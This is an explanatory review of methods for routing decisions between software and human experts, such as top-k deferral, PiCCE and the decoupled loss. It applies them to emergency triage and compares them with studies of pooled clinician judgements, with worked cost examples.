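The weight on each option is the sum of the penalties for all the other options. An option with a low penalty therefore gets a large weight, and training raises its probability.

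The number k does not appear anywhere in this formula. To see why, start with the cost of the chosen panel and rewrite it as a charge for each option left out. For n options, with C as the total cost of all of them, the panel's loss equals:

Σ (C − μⱼ), over every j not in S, minus (n − k − 1) · C

The last part depends on k, but the router cannot affect it, so training can ignore it. The surrogate replaces the remaining part with a smooth upper bound. A hospital could therefore train the router once, then ask two clinicians per case on a quiet night and one on a busy night.

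Montreuil and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper by Mao, Mohri and Zhong used the same formula to choose a single expert. They add a proof that the formula also leads to the best panel when k is greater than 1, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The limit they prove on the remaining error gets looser as k grows.

With enough data, each option's probability becomes proportional to its weight. For the example patient, the probabilities are about 22.0% for the nurse, 21.7% for the general practitioner, 21.4% for the emergency physician, 20.2% for "urgent" and 14.7% for "not urgent". The order is right, but the gaps between the clinicians are tiny, so a router trained on a few hundred cases could easily put them in the wrong order.

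### Letting the number of experts vary

An easy case may need one opinion and a hard one may need four. Montreuil and colleagues handle this with a second model that chooses k for each case. They train it after the router, when the ranking is already fixed. Its loss is:

(error of the panel's combined answer) + λ · (cost based on the panel's total fees)

The setting λ controls how much fees matter. For each training case, the researchers work out what the top-ranked expert would have answered alone, what the top two would have answered together, and so on up to the full list. The second model learns from these results which panel size best balances error and fees for each kind of case. When a new case arrives, the model chooses the panel size before any expert answers.

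This loss is based on the panel's joint decision, unlike the summed loss. The rule for combining the answers can vary, and the paper tests majority votes, weighted votes and averages. A triage service could instead use "urgent if anyone says urgent", but the paper does not test that rule.

### What the experiments found

Montreuil and colleagues use tumour boards as a main example of why one expert is not enough, but their tests use house prices and standard image collections.

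The main test used California Housing, a set of 20,640 records from the 1990 census. The task was to predict the median house value in an area. The panel could include up to six models, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the state. Five acted as experts, with consultation fees from 0.03 to 0.05, and the sixth was the main model, which had no fee. The best single model had an error of 15.72 on validation data.

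| Measure | Adaptive panel | Fixed-size panel |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum error | 6.23, with 4.77 models on average | 6.21, with all six models |
| Error of the panel's average | 8.53 | 10.08 |

Nobody could achieve the first row's result in practice. "Minimum error" is the error of whichever panel member came closest to the true price, and picking that member would require knowing the true price. This measure also can't get worse as a panel grows, so asking all six models always gives the lowest figure. The result does show that the adaptive panel nearly always included a model about as good as the best available, for 22% less in fees (0.156 against 0.200).

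The equivalent in triage would be to count a decision as correct if any clinician on the panel was right. If one says "urgent" and the other says "not urgent", one of them must be right, but the patient still needs a single decision. The image tests include a measure of this kind, called top-k accuracy. It would be useless for a yes-or-no triage question, because a panel could score 100% by always including both possible answers.

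The second row gives the error of the panel's average prediction, and the system can compute that average without hindsight. The adaptive panel's error was 15% lower than the fixed-size panel's, and its fees were 0.095, about half the cost of asking everyone. Adding more models could make the average worse, since a model trained on one part of California may be badly wrong about another.

The gains over fixed-size panels were smaller on images. Using CIFAR-10, the researchers simulated six experts, each right 94% of the time on five of the ten kinds of object and guessing at random on the rest. With majority voting, the best adaptive panel reached 95.5% accuracy and the best fixed-size panel 94.7%, at almost the same cost.

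In a test on photographs of house numbers, six weak models with accuracies between 56% and 67% served as the experts. The adaptive panel reached 71.6% by majority vote, but asking too many models lowered accuracy. On a third image collection, CIFAR-100, larger panels did not lower accuracy. Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to the absence of poor experts, since each simulated expert was highly reliable on its own group of classes.

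These results support varying the size of a panel, particularly when some of the available experts are weak. They provide little evidence about whether the system chose the right combination of experts, because the paper does not measure how often the experts made the same mistakes.

### When two clinicians miss the same patients

Suppose clinicians A, B and C charge the same fee, and 100 urgent patients arrive. A and B miss the same 10 patients, and C misses 12 others. The panel treats a patient as urgent if any of its members says so.

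Top-k deferral with k = 2 chooses A and B because they have the lowest individual error rates. Together they miss 10 patients, as many as A alone, while A and C together would miss none.

The next table shows the costs for one patient with a 20% chance of being urgent. Each consultation costs 0.5 and under-triage costs 50, as before. For simplicity, the example assumes that no clinician rates a non-urgent patient as urgent, and the ranking excludes the software's answers.

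| Panel | Urgent patients missed, out of 100 | Summed loss | Real expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A and C | 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

Among the pairs, A and B have the lowest summed loss, so the proof is correct and the router works as designed. But the actual loss for that pair is twice that for A and C. More training data wouldn't help, because the summed loss depends only on how often each clinician is wrong, not on whether they are wrong about the same patients.

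The adaptive version can't choose A and C either. It only decides how many clinicians to take from the top of the same ranking, so its options are A alone, A and B, or all three. (If the ranking put B first, the options would be B alone, B and A, or all three.) Its lowest possible cost here is 1.5, either from accepting A's misses or from including B, who adds nothing, to reach C. Under a majority vote, even the full panel would fail, because A and B would outvote C on the 10 patients they both miss.

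Verma and colleagues' cut-off has the same limitation. Any cut-off low enough to let C in would let B in as well.

The example is extreme, but a much smaller overlap can cause the same problem. If all three clinicians made their mistakes independently, A and B would both miss 10% × 10% = 1.0% of urgent patients, while A and C would both miss 10% × 12% = 1.2%. Ranking B above C would then be correct. Now suppose that C's mistakes remain independent of A's but B's do not. C becomes the better partner once B misses more than 12% of the patients that A misses, which is only slightly higher than B's overall miss rate of 10%.

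A large panel may be no better than one person if its members tend to make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that as members' errors become almost perfectly correlated, a committee of fixed size performs like a single member, however many votes it requires for a decision. Clinical studies of pooled judgements can show how much clinicians' mistakes overlap in practice.

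Top-k deferral can partly avoid this problem because its ranking can change from patient to patient. Suppose the 10 patients whom A and B miss all take a diabetes drug that hides the usual signs, and the drug is in their records. A well-trained router would learn that A and B do badly with such patients and would rank C first for them. The problem remains when nothing in the records distinguishes these patients. A second opinion matters most in those cases, since a router that could identify the patients in advance would just send them to C.

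The older method of Keswani and colleagues does better on this example because its loss is calculated from the panel's combined answer. If s is the total weight of the experts who say "urgent", their formula gives "urgent" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 2s)). With a weight of 1 for each panel member, this probability is 95% when both say "urgent", 73% when one does and 27% when neither does. Averaged over the 100 urgent patients, the training loss is 0.175 for A and B and 0.107 for A and C, so training would favour A and C, the better pair.

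This does not guarantee that the system would choose A and C. The limit on panel size applies only after training, when the system picks a few experts from a full set of weights. The method also needs every expert's answer on the training cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that few organisations have these.

A simple alternative would be to choose the first clinician as top-k deferral does, then add the clinician who catches the most patients the first one misses, relative to their fee. In the example, this selects A and then C. This method requires records of how clinicians perform on the same patients, as well as each clinician's error rate. A rota of 20 clinicians has 190 pairs to compare, and many of those pairs may never have assessed the same patient.

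## How does a system learn which clinicians to trust?

A router has to estimate how likely each clinician is to be right, whether it sends a case to one clinician or to the top k. Adding clinicians to the list can make the whole system less accurate, including on the cases the software answers itself, even though the router doesn't have to send the new clinicians any cases. Training also requires every clinician's answer to every case, from a staff that never changes, and hospitals rarely have such records.

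The evidence again comes from machine learning research. Several tests used real people's answers, and two used images of tissue, but none had clinicians making decisions about patients.

### Why a larger pool can do harm

In the standard loss for several experts, the experts' outputs share a total of 1 with the software's own answers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, worked out what this does to the software's own answers. If η(y | x) is the true probability of answer y, and aⱼ(x) is expert j's chance of being right, the output for that answer settles at:

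η(y | x) / (1 + Σⱼ aⱼ(x))

Every extra expert makes the denominator larger. Suppose the two likeliest answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, a margin of 0.30. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the margin shrinks to 0.30 ÷ 1.8, or 0.17. With ten such experts, it shrinks to 0.30 ÷ 9, or 0.03. The order is still correct, so unlimited data would lead to the right choice, but with a realistic amount of data, a small estimation error is enough to swap the two answers.

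Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with simulated "dog experts". Each expert was best at five breeds, was 75% accurate on other breeds, and guessed at everything else. Each new expert specialised in five new breeds, so an ideal system could only have improved. But the system's error rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with twenty, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss.

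The one-vs-all result is odd because that loss has no shared total to divide up, and Verma and colleagues had found it the more reliable of the two losses with up to ten experts. Liu and colleagues blame the same cause for both results. Another possibility is that twenty experts add twenty terms to the loss, so training focuses mostly on predicting the experts and too little on recognising the picture.

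### Crediting one expert per case

Liu and colleagues' remedy is called PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert). The standard loss credits every expert who got a training case right, while PiCCE credits only the one of those experts the system already scores highest. The denominator then becomes 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so it can't exceed 2. In the example above, the margin stays at 0.15 or more no matter how many experts join. In the dog test, PiCCE's error fell slightly as the pool grew, from 42.1% to 41.3%.

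The table gives the system's error in two tests with real people's answers.

| Images | Experts | Standard loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Mouse bone | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Colon tissue | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Colon tissue | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The mouse-bone experts were eight professional annotators who had each labelled all 7,240 microscope images. With all eight available, the PiCCE system handled 61% of the images without an expert, against 44% for the standard system, and was also more accurate. In the colon test, two of the experts were real pathologists and the other six were simulations modelled on them. PiCCE's error still rose in that test as the pool of experts grew, so it only reduced the problem.

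PiCCE also comes with a proof that it finds the best expert, but the proof needs an assumption. The most accurate expert must also be the one who adds most to any group of colleagues. Clinicians A, B and C from the previous section break it, because adding A to B catches nobody new, while adding the less accurate C catches everyone. (The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, so PiCCE might still cope.)

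### Scoring each expert separately

Because the outputs sum to 1, crediting one expert lowers the other experts' scores, even if they were right too. Suppose a general practitioner and a heart specialist both do well on common cases, but only the specialist recognises a rare condition. If the general practitioner starts with a slightly higher score, the general practitioner gets the credit for each common case and the specialist's score falls. The gap widens with training, and the system may overlook the specialist on the rare cases as well.

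Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that PiCCE pushes correct experts down in this way. They also simulated a rare specialist. In cases where the specialist and at least one other expert were right, PiCCE never chose the specialist, while their own method did so 99.4% of the time. Choosing another expert who was also right does no harm in those cases, but the danger is in similar-looking cases that only the specialist would get right.

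Their method, the decoupled surrogate, gets rid of the shared total. The software's outputs p for the possible answers add up to 1, and each expert j has a separate output uⱼ between 0 and 1. Let tⱼ be 1 if expert j got the training case right and 0 if not. With J experts, the loss for one case is:

−log p(y | x) − (λ / J) · Σⱼ [ tⱼ · log uⱼ(x) + (1 − tⱼ) · log(1 − uⱼ(x)) ]

The setting λ controls how much the expert estimates count relative to the software's own answer. Training raises the score of every expert who was right, whatever the others said, and dividing by J keeps a large pool of experts from outweighing the classifier. For the example patient with an 8% chance of being urgent, the outputs settle at the true probabilities of 0.92 for "not urgent" and 0.854 for the nurse being right. The standard single-expert loss gave 0.50 and 0.46.

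Montreuil and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, using simulated experts who tended to be right about the same images.

| Method | Accuracy with 8 experts | Accuracy with 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Standard loss | 81.5% | 71.2% |

PiCCE's performance held steady as the pool of experts grew, as Liu and colleagues would predict, but it was about five points worse than using no experts. Only the decoupled system performed better with experts than without them.

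The differences nearly disappear with real people's answers. CIFAR-10H contains the same kind of photographs, labelled by thousands of volunteers, with 20 answers per image. On this set, the decoupled system reached 96.2%, PiCCE and the standard loss both reached 95.6%, and the classifier alone reached 88.9%. Each "expert" in this test was made up of different people's answers to different images, so no method could have learned one person's strengths. Nobody has yet shown that the decoupled loss helps with a real team of clinicians.

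A loss function with a formal guarantee can still train a system poorly. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) designed a family of losses that are guaranteed, under mild conditions, to produce a perfect system whenever the chosen type of model allows one. When Montreuil and colleagues used one of these losses to train a system on the CIFAR-10 photographs, its classifier was right about 10% of the time, which is what guessing among ten categories would achieve.

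### Too few decisions per clinician

Even with the best loss, a system can't learn much about a clinician from a handful of cases, and data are scarcest for urgent patients, where they matter most. If 8% of patients are urgent, 200 recorded decisions include about 16 urgent patients. On average, a clinician with 90% sensitivity would miss one or two, and a clinician with 75% sensitivity would miss four. By chance alone, the weaker clinician would miss no more than the stronger one about 18% of the time.

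Some methods estimate the expert decisions that are missing from the data. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes one by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) that learns to approximate an expert's decisions from a limited sample, so it needs fewer real ones. But the approximation can't reproduce a blind spot that never showed up in the sample.

Probabilistic learning to defer, which Nguyen, Do and Carneiro introduced in 2025, handles data in which only some of the experts have answered each case. It uses expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating the missing information from the current model and refitting the model using those estimates, weighted by how probable they are. In a hospital, though, answers aren't missing at random. Senior physicians see the patients someone was already worried about, so their record can look worse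 than a junior colleague's. The method can correct for this only if the reason for the worry is in the data.

### Limits on workload

A router that always picks the best clinician will soon overload that clinician. Nguyen and colleagues build a limit on each expert's share of the work into the same procedure. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) accounts for each expert's capacity and for some mistakes being more serious than others.

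With a limit in place, the system should give the best clinician the cases where their advantage over the others is largest, even if they are more likely to be right on other cases. Suppose a physician has time for one of two patients, and a nurse will see the other. On the first patient, the physician would be right 95% of the time and the nurse 93%. On the second, the physician would be right 80% of the time and the nurse 60%. Giving the physician the first patient yields 1.55 correct decisions on average (0.95 + 0.60), while giving them the second yields 1.73 (0.80 + 0.93). A limit is harder to apply in an emergency department than on a fixed list of cases, because the system may have to decide about the first patient before the second arrives.

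### Changing rosters

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, designed a router that keeps learning while staff come and go and their accuracy drifts. For each case it:

1. checks which experts are available and scores them alongside the software's own possible answers;
2. usually takes the option with the highest score, but occasionally picks one at random;
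3. finds out whether the option it took was right, and learns nothing about the others;
4. updates its scores, giving more weight to results from options it rarely tries.

Without the random picks, the router would have no way to detect that a clinician it had stopped choosing had improved. The researchers proved that, under some technical assumptions, the average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. Progress is slow, since halving the guaranteed limit on this shortfall takes about eight times as many cases.

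The random choices are a serious obstacle in medicine. Under the schedule in the main proof, the router still makes 10% of its choices at random by the thousandth case, and these include the software's own answers as well as the clinicians. With two possible answers and three clinicians on duty, that would send 2% of patients to the waiting room at random. A hospital could limit the random choices to clinicians competent to see the patient, but the proof assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, and a triage service may never find out what happened to someone it sent home.

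In their main test, Dang and colleagues used 100,000 news stories to test a router with three simulated experts whose specialities and availability changed over time. The router kept choosing experts who were accurate on the stories it gave them. In a second test, which used real people's labels for CIFAR-10H photographs, the router beat a rule based on the software's confidence. Neither test used medical data or clinicians.

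### Clinicians the system has never seen

A locum on a first shift has no record. Bary and colleagues describe two methods for handling this, one by Tailor and colleagues (2024) and one by Strong and colleagues (2025). In both, the router selects cases for the newcomer using a small set of their answers to cases with known outcomes, instead of learning about named individuals.

Strong and colleagues' version uses Bayesian estimates, which start from what is typical and change as evidence comes in. As a simple example, suppose clinicians in a department are right 80% of the time, and the system counts this as 20 past cases, 16 of them correct. A newcomer who gets all 10 test cases right would get an estimate of 26 out of 30, or 87%, instead of 100%. Ten ordinary triage cases might well include no urgent patient, so a department would have to choose the test cases deliberately.

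### The price of asking everyone

With 20 clinicians and 5,000 training cases, standard training needs 100,000 readings, because every clinician reads every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs at most one reading per case. The algorithm keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the data. For each case it picks one clinician at random, and it is more likely to request that clinician's answer when the remaining rules disagree about that clinician. It then gives extra weight to the answers it was unlikely to request, so that the sample still represents the full data.

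Across ten public datasets, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. Much of that saving comes simply from asking no more than one expert per case. This halves the number of queries in the datasets with two experts and cuts it to under 4% in the largest test, which had 26. All the experts were simulations that were always right about one category and guessed at the rest, and none of the tests involved clinical decisions.

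The algorithm's weights would not apply to old hospital records. These records also usually hold one clinician's decision per case, but that clinician was not chosen at random.

### Routing without training

Bary and colleagues' own method does not train a router. It uses conformal inference to choose a set of plausible answers, whereas Verma and colleagues used it to choose a set of experts. If the set contains one answer, the system gives it. If it contains several, the system asks the expert who has been best at telling those answers apart in the past. A new clinician can be added by adding their record, without retraining anything.

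On CIFAR-10H, the best version was right on 99.6% of images. The software alone scored 92.4%, and always asking the most accurate person available scored 99.0%. Bary and colleagues report up to 11 times less work for experts, but this figure measures the reduction in images per person asked, and the system spread the work across more people. It still consulted at least one person on 63% of the images. The result also assumes that the system has a good record of each person's past answers. In one test, accuracy fell below that of the best available person when the system had only about 150 past answers from each. No clinicians took part, and the images were everyday photographs.

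The method helps little with a yes-or-no triage question. Whenever the software's prediction is uncertain, the set contains both "urgent" and "not urgent", so the system picks the clinician with the best overall record. It would be more useful on a five-level scale, where one nurse may be especially good at telling level 2 from level 3.

### When a panel decides what is correct

Most of these methods judge clinicians against a correct answer, which in medicine is often the majority vote of a panel. This favours the panel's members. Suppose a panel of three clinicians answers a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each will agree with the majority 84% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. An equally accurate clinician outside the panel will agree with it only 74% of the time. A router trained on these labels would learn a difference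 of ten percentage points between equally accurate clinicians.

Shared errors make this much worse. Suppose A, B and C from the previous section label the 100 urgent patients by majority. A and B both miss 10 patients and outvote C on them, so those patients are recorded as "not urgent". A and B then appear to be right every time, while C appears to be wrong on 22 patients, including the 10 whom only C recognised as urgent and the 12 C really missed. C's true accuracy is 88% but the recorded figure is 78%, so the router learns to avoid the one clinician who could have caught the others' mistakes. Software trained on the same labels learns A and B's shared errors too, and collecting more cases doesn't help.

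It is often hard to tell from a published result whether this has happened. Liu and colleagues left a third pathologist out of their colon test for being nearly perfect, with 99% accuracy. They don't say who set the reference labels, so the figure could reflect exceptional skill or labels that rested largely on that pathologist's own readings.

Scoring clinicians against a label that leaves out their own vote removes the advantage of being on the panel. It would not help C, because A and B would still agree with each other against C on all 22 patients. An outcome that no panel votes on, such as the biopsy results that Dvijotham and colleagues used, avoids both problems, but only patients someone was worried about have a biopsy.

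## When do several clinicians judge better than one?

A router can pick a good panel only if some panels judge better than their members do. Whether they do depends on the rule for combining the members' judgements and on whether the members tend to be wrong about the same patients. This evidence is closer to medicine than the routing experiments because it comes from real clinicians' judgements. But most of the studies used stored images or written cases, and the researchers later used a computer to group answers that clinicians had given alone. The studies measured accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

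### What a majority vote can do

Suppose three clinicians each judge 85% of cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so one clinician's mistake on a patient says nothing about whether the others will make it too. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

The vote is therefore right about 94% of the time, and a vote of five such clinicians would be right 97% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when clinicians are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

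Both effects can occur among patients in the same waiting room. Suppose one patient in ten looks healthier than they are. Each clinician judges 40% of these patients correctly and 90% of the others, so each clinician's overall accuracy is still 85%.

| Patients | Share of all patients | One clinician right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 40% | 35.2% |
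| All | 100% | 85% | 91.0% |

The gain is three percentage points smaller than expected, even though the clinicians didn't copy each other, because the same patients mislead them all. A very large panel would be right about 90% of patients, slightly fewer than a panel of three, because it would judge every ordinary patient correctly and every deceptive one incorrectly.

Unequal skill also weakens a vote. If one clinician is right 95% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 88.9% of the time. That is better than the average member (78%) but worse than the best one. The two weaker clinicians would each need to be right more than about 81% of the time for the vote to beat the strongest clinician alone.

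*Diagnoses*, an account from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2016 study in *PNAS* by Kurvers and colleagues, which the institute led. They pooled more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, either by majority vote or by following the most confident doctor. The group beat its best member only when the doctors were about equally accurate. When accuracy differed too much, pooling gave worse results than relying on the best doctor, and this held for different group sizes. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same condition for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine.

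How much a group's members can differ in accuracy and still benefit from combining their judgments depends on how much their errors overlap. Steyvers and Kumar describe this for pairs of a person and an AI model. A much less accurate partner can still help if the two make nearly unrelated errors, but they have to be closer in accuracy if their errors are strongly correlated.

One remedy is to give more weight to the votes of better clinicians. A standard formula gives a clinician who is right with probability p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). The clinician who is right 95% of the time gets 2.94, and the two who are right 70% of the time get 0.85 each, so those two can't outvote the first. But the system then always follows the best clinician, and the hospital pays for two opinions that never change the decision.

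### "Urgent if anyone says urgent"

A majority vote treats missed urgent cases and false alarms as equally bad, which is rarely right in triage. The "anyone" rule classes a patient as urgent if at least one clinician does. The table compares the rules for 1,000 patients, 80 of them urgent, assuming that each clinician has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 and that all mistakes are independent.

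| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.900 | 0.850 | 8 | 138 |
| Two, urgent if anyone says so | 0.990 | 0.723 | 0.8 | 255 |
| Two, urgent only if both say so | 0.810 | 0.978 | 15 | 21 |
| Three, majority | 0.972 | 0.939 | 2.2 | 56 |
| Three, urgent if anyone says so | 0.999 | 0.614 | 0.1 | 355 |

With two clinicians, the "anyone" rule avoids about seven misses but adds 117 false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but misses nearly twice as many urgent patients as one clinician would. A majority of three produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than one clinician, but needs a third person.

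These rules differ only in the share of readers who must ask for a recall before the woman is recalled, which *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) calls a quorum. The study used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist caught 76.2% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 33.6% of the women without cancer. Wolf and colleagues drew groups at random, chose the quorum using half the mammograms and tested it on the other half. With a low quorum, groups of five caught 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as one radiologist. With a higher quorum, they caught about as many cancers as one radiologist and cut false alarms to 22.6%. The gains levelled off at around nine readers.

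Those groups also beat their own best member, which fits the condition that members have similar skill. But the false-alarm rate in this test, one in three, was far above the rates in the screening programmes described earlier, so the readers may not have behaved as they do at work.

A low quorum leads to more false alarms in real screening. In the Dutch programme described in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader's extra recalls included about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found.

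Discussing the disputed cases can avoid this. *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women, reports that consensus decisions found cancer in 0.78% of the women, compared with 0.68% for the first reader alone. False alarms fell from 2.85% to 2.35%. But reaching a consensus takes time that an emergency department may not have.

### Two can be worth asking when one is not

The example patient still has an 8% chance of being urgent. The loss is still 2 for over-triage and 0.5 for each consultation, but the loss for under-triage rises from 50 to 150, as it might for a condition that kills quickly. The clinicians are as accurate as in the table above, and the system sends them the case at the same time.

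| Option | Working | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send to the waiting room | 0.08 × 150 | 12.00 |
| Treat as urgent | 0.92 × 2 | 1.84 |
| Ask one clinician | 0.5 + (0.08 × 0.10 × 150) + (0.92 × 0.15 × 2) | 1.98 |
| Ask two, "anyone" rule | 1.0 + (0.08 × 0.01 × 150) + (0.92 × 0.2775 × 2) | 1.63 |
| Ask three, majority | 1.5 + (0.08 × 0.028 × 150) + (0.92 × 0.061 × 2) | 1.95 |

Asking one clinician here is worse than treating every such patient as urgent, because the clinician would miss 10% of the urgent patients, which adds 1.20 to the expected loss. Asking a second clinician as well cuts that 1.20 to 0.12, and this reduction outweighs the extra consultation and the extra false alarms. A system that considered asking two clinicians only if asking one was worthwhile would therefore miss the best option.

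The result holds only within limits. If under-triage cost less than about 102, one clinician would be enough, and above about 412 it would be cheapest to treat the patient as urgent without asking. With the cost fixed at 150, the best choice depends on the patient's chance of being urgent:

- below about 0.6%, the waiting room;
- from 0.6% to 5.5%, one clinician;
- from 5.5% to 15.1%, two clinicians;
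- above 15.1%, treat as urgent without asking.

This assumes that the two clinicians' mistakes are independent, so that both miss only 1% of urgent patients (10% × 10%). Suppose instead that both miss the same 5% of urgent patients, with false alarms unchanged. The expected loss from asking two becomes 1.0 + (0.08 × 0.05 × 150) + 0.51 = 2.11, which is worse than asking one clinician or nobody. Each clinician is as accurate as before, so their individual records would not show the problem.

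Using two clinicians breaks even with treating the patient as urgent when about 2.7% of urgent patients are missed by both. This means the second clinician has to catch at least 73% of the urgent patients the first one misses.

Overlapping false alarms, by contrast, lower the cost of the "anyone" rule, because two clinicians who raise false alarms on the same patients disturb fewer people in total. But in this example, even if every false alarm overlapped, two clinicians who shared 5% of misses would have a cost of 1.88, still more than 1.84.

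### How much real clinicians' misses overlap

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* gives figures for eight radiologists who read in 28 different pairs. One reader alone found 63.9% of the cancers. If misses were independent, a second reader would have found the same share of the remaining cancers, raising the total to 87%. With a consensus discussion, the pairs actually found 68.6%, so the second reader added only about 13% of the cancers the first one missed.

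Human error accounts for only part of that gap. Some cancers that appear between two screening rounds were probably invisible on the earlier mammogram, and no number of readers would have found them. The distinction hardly matters when deciding whom to ask, because a second opinion doesn't help in either case.

It mattered who the second reader was. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

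The readers in Wolf and colleagues' data were also not fully independent. Five independent readers of average accuracy, voting by simple majority, would have caught about 91% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of about 21%. The real groups could catch 86% of cancers or keep the false-alarm rate to 23%, but could not do both at once.

### Pooling diagnoses

Diagnosis is open-ended, whereas a clinician reading a mammogram chooses between two answers. Two clinicians who get a diagnosis wrong will often give different wrong answers, so a correct answer can win with only a few votes.

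*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students practise. The 2,069 users each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. To pool the lists, the researchers gave a first choice one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point, then added them up. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

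Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Adding a second person raised accuracy by 12.5 points, more than half of that gain, and groups of five were 17.8 points more accurate than individuals. On cases in a specialist's own field, pairs of non-specialists were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 66.3% for single specialists.

Part of the gain for pairs probably comes from the scoring. As with top-k accuracy, a longer list has more chances to be right. A user could choose to list only one diagnosis, while the pooled list had room for three, so two physicians who disagreed could score a success if either was right. The benefit for larger groups is real, because groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points under the strictest scoring, which counted one diagnosis from each user and one from the group. A physician on the research team decided by hand whether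 each answer matched the right one, a method that *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticises as slow and open to disagreement.

Two smaller studies come closer to triage settings. *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) found that pooling medical students' independent decisions improved their diagnoses. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) found the same for general practitioners. Both studies tested diagnosis, not urgency, though, and a nurse can often tell that a patient is in danger without knowing why.

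### Adding language models to the group

If clinicians trained in similar ways share blind spots, a language model might give a better second opinion than another clinician. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 cases from the same platform, with 40,762 answers from physicians and answers from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They weighted each model's answers by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and gave all physicians the same weight because many had answered only a few cases.

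All five models together beat 85% of the physicians. Adding a single physician still improved the result for every model, and groups that mixed physicians and models beat groups of only physicians or only models. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models also improved the group's result.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five diagnoses, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, particularly when they were wrong, so a panel of five models is less varied than it might seem.

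Physicians and models made different errors, but the errors were not independent. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a model got wrong, so those cases were harder for people too.

The size of the benefit today is uncertain. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Adding a physician helped the best model least, which suggests that the gain has since shrunk. Zöller and colleagues also regard the improvement they measured as an upper limit for ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine ones. Nobody in the study had to act on the pooled answer.

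### Which cases deserve a second opinion

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of choosing which cases get a second opinion. 115 American pathologists each read 60 of 240 breast biopsies and sorted them into four categories, from benign to invasive cancer. The researchers then simulated every possible combination of three pathologists on each biopsy, more than 5 million in all. If the first two disagreed, the third broke the tie, and if all three disagreed, the middle diagnosis counted. The researchers treated the consensus of three experts as the correct diagnosis.

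| Strategy | Wrong category |
|---|---|
| One pathologist | 24.7% |
| Second opinion only if the first says invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Second opinion if the first pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Second opinion on every biopsy | 18.1% |
| Second opinion on every biopsy, high-volume pathologists only | 14.3% |

Most American laboratories with a policy on second opinions require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer, but this was the only one of the 12 strategies without a statistically significant benefit. Pathologists misjudged only 3.9% of invasive cancers, so a second reader had little to correct. A triage system could easily repeat this mistake by sending its most alarming cases to a panel, when a panel would help more with the most doubtful ones.

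Getting a second opinion only when the first pathologist wanted one, which was for 35% of readings, worked nearly as well as getting one for every reading, so the pathologists had a fair idea of which cases were difficult. But they also made errors on cases they had not marked as difficult, and second opinions reduced those errors too.

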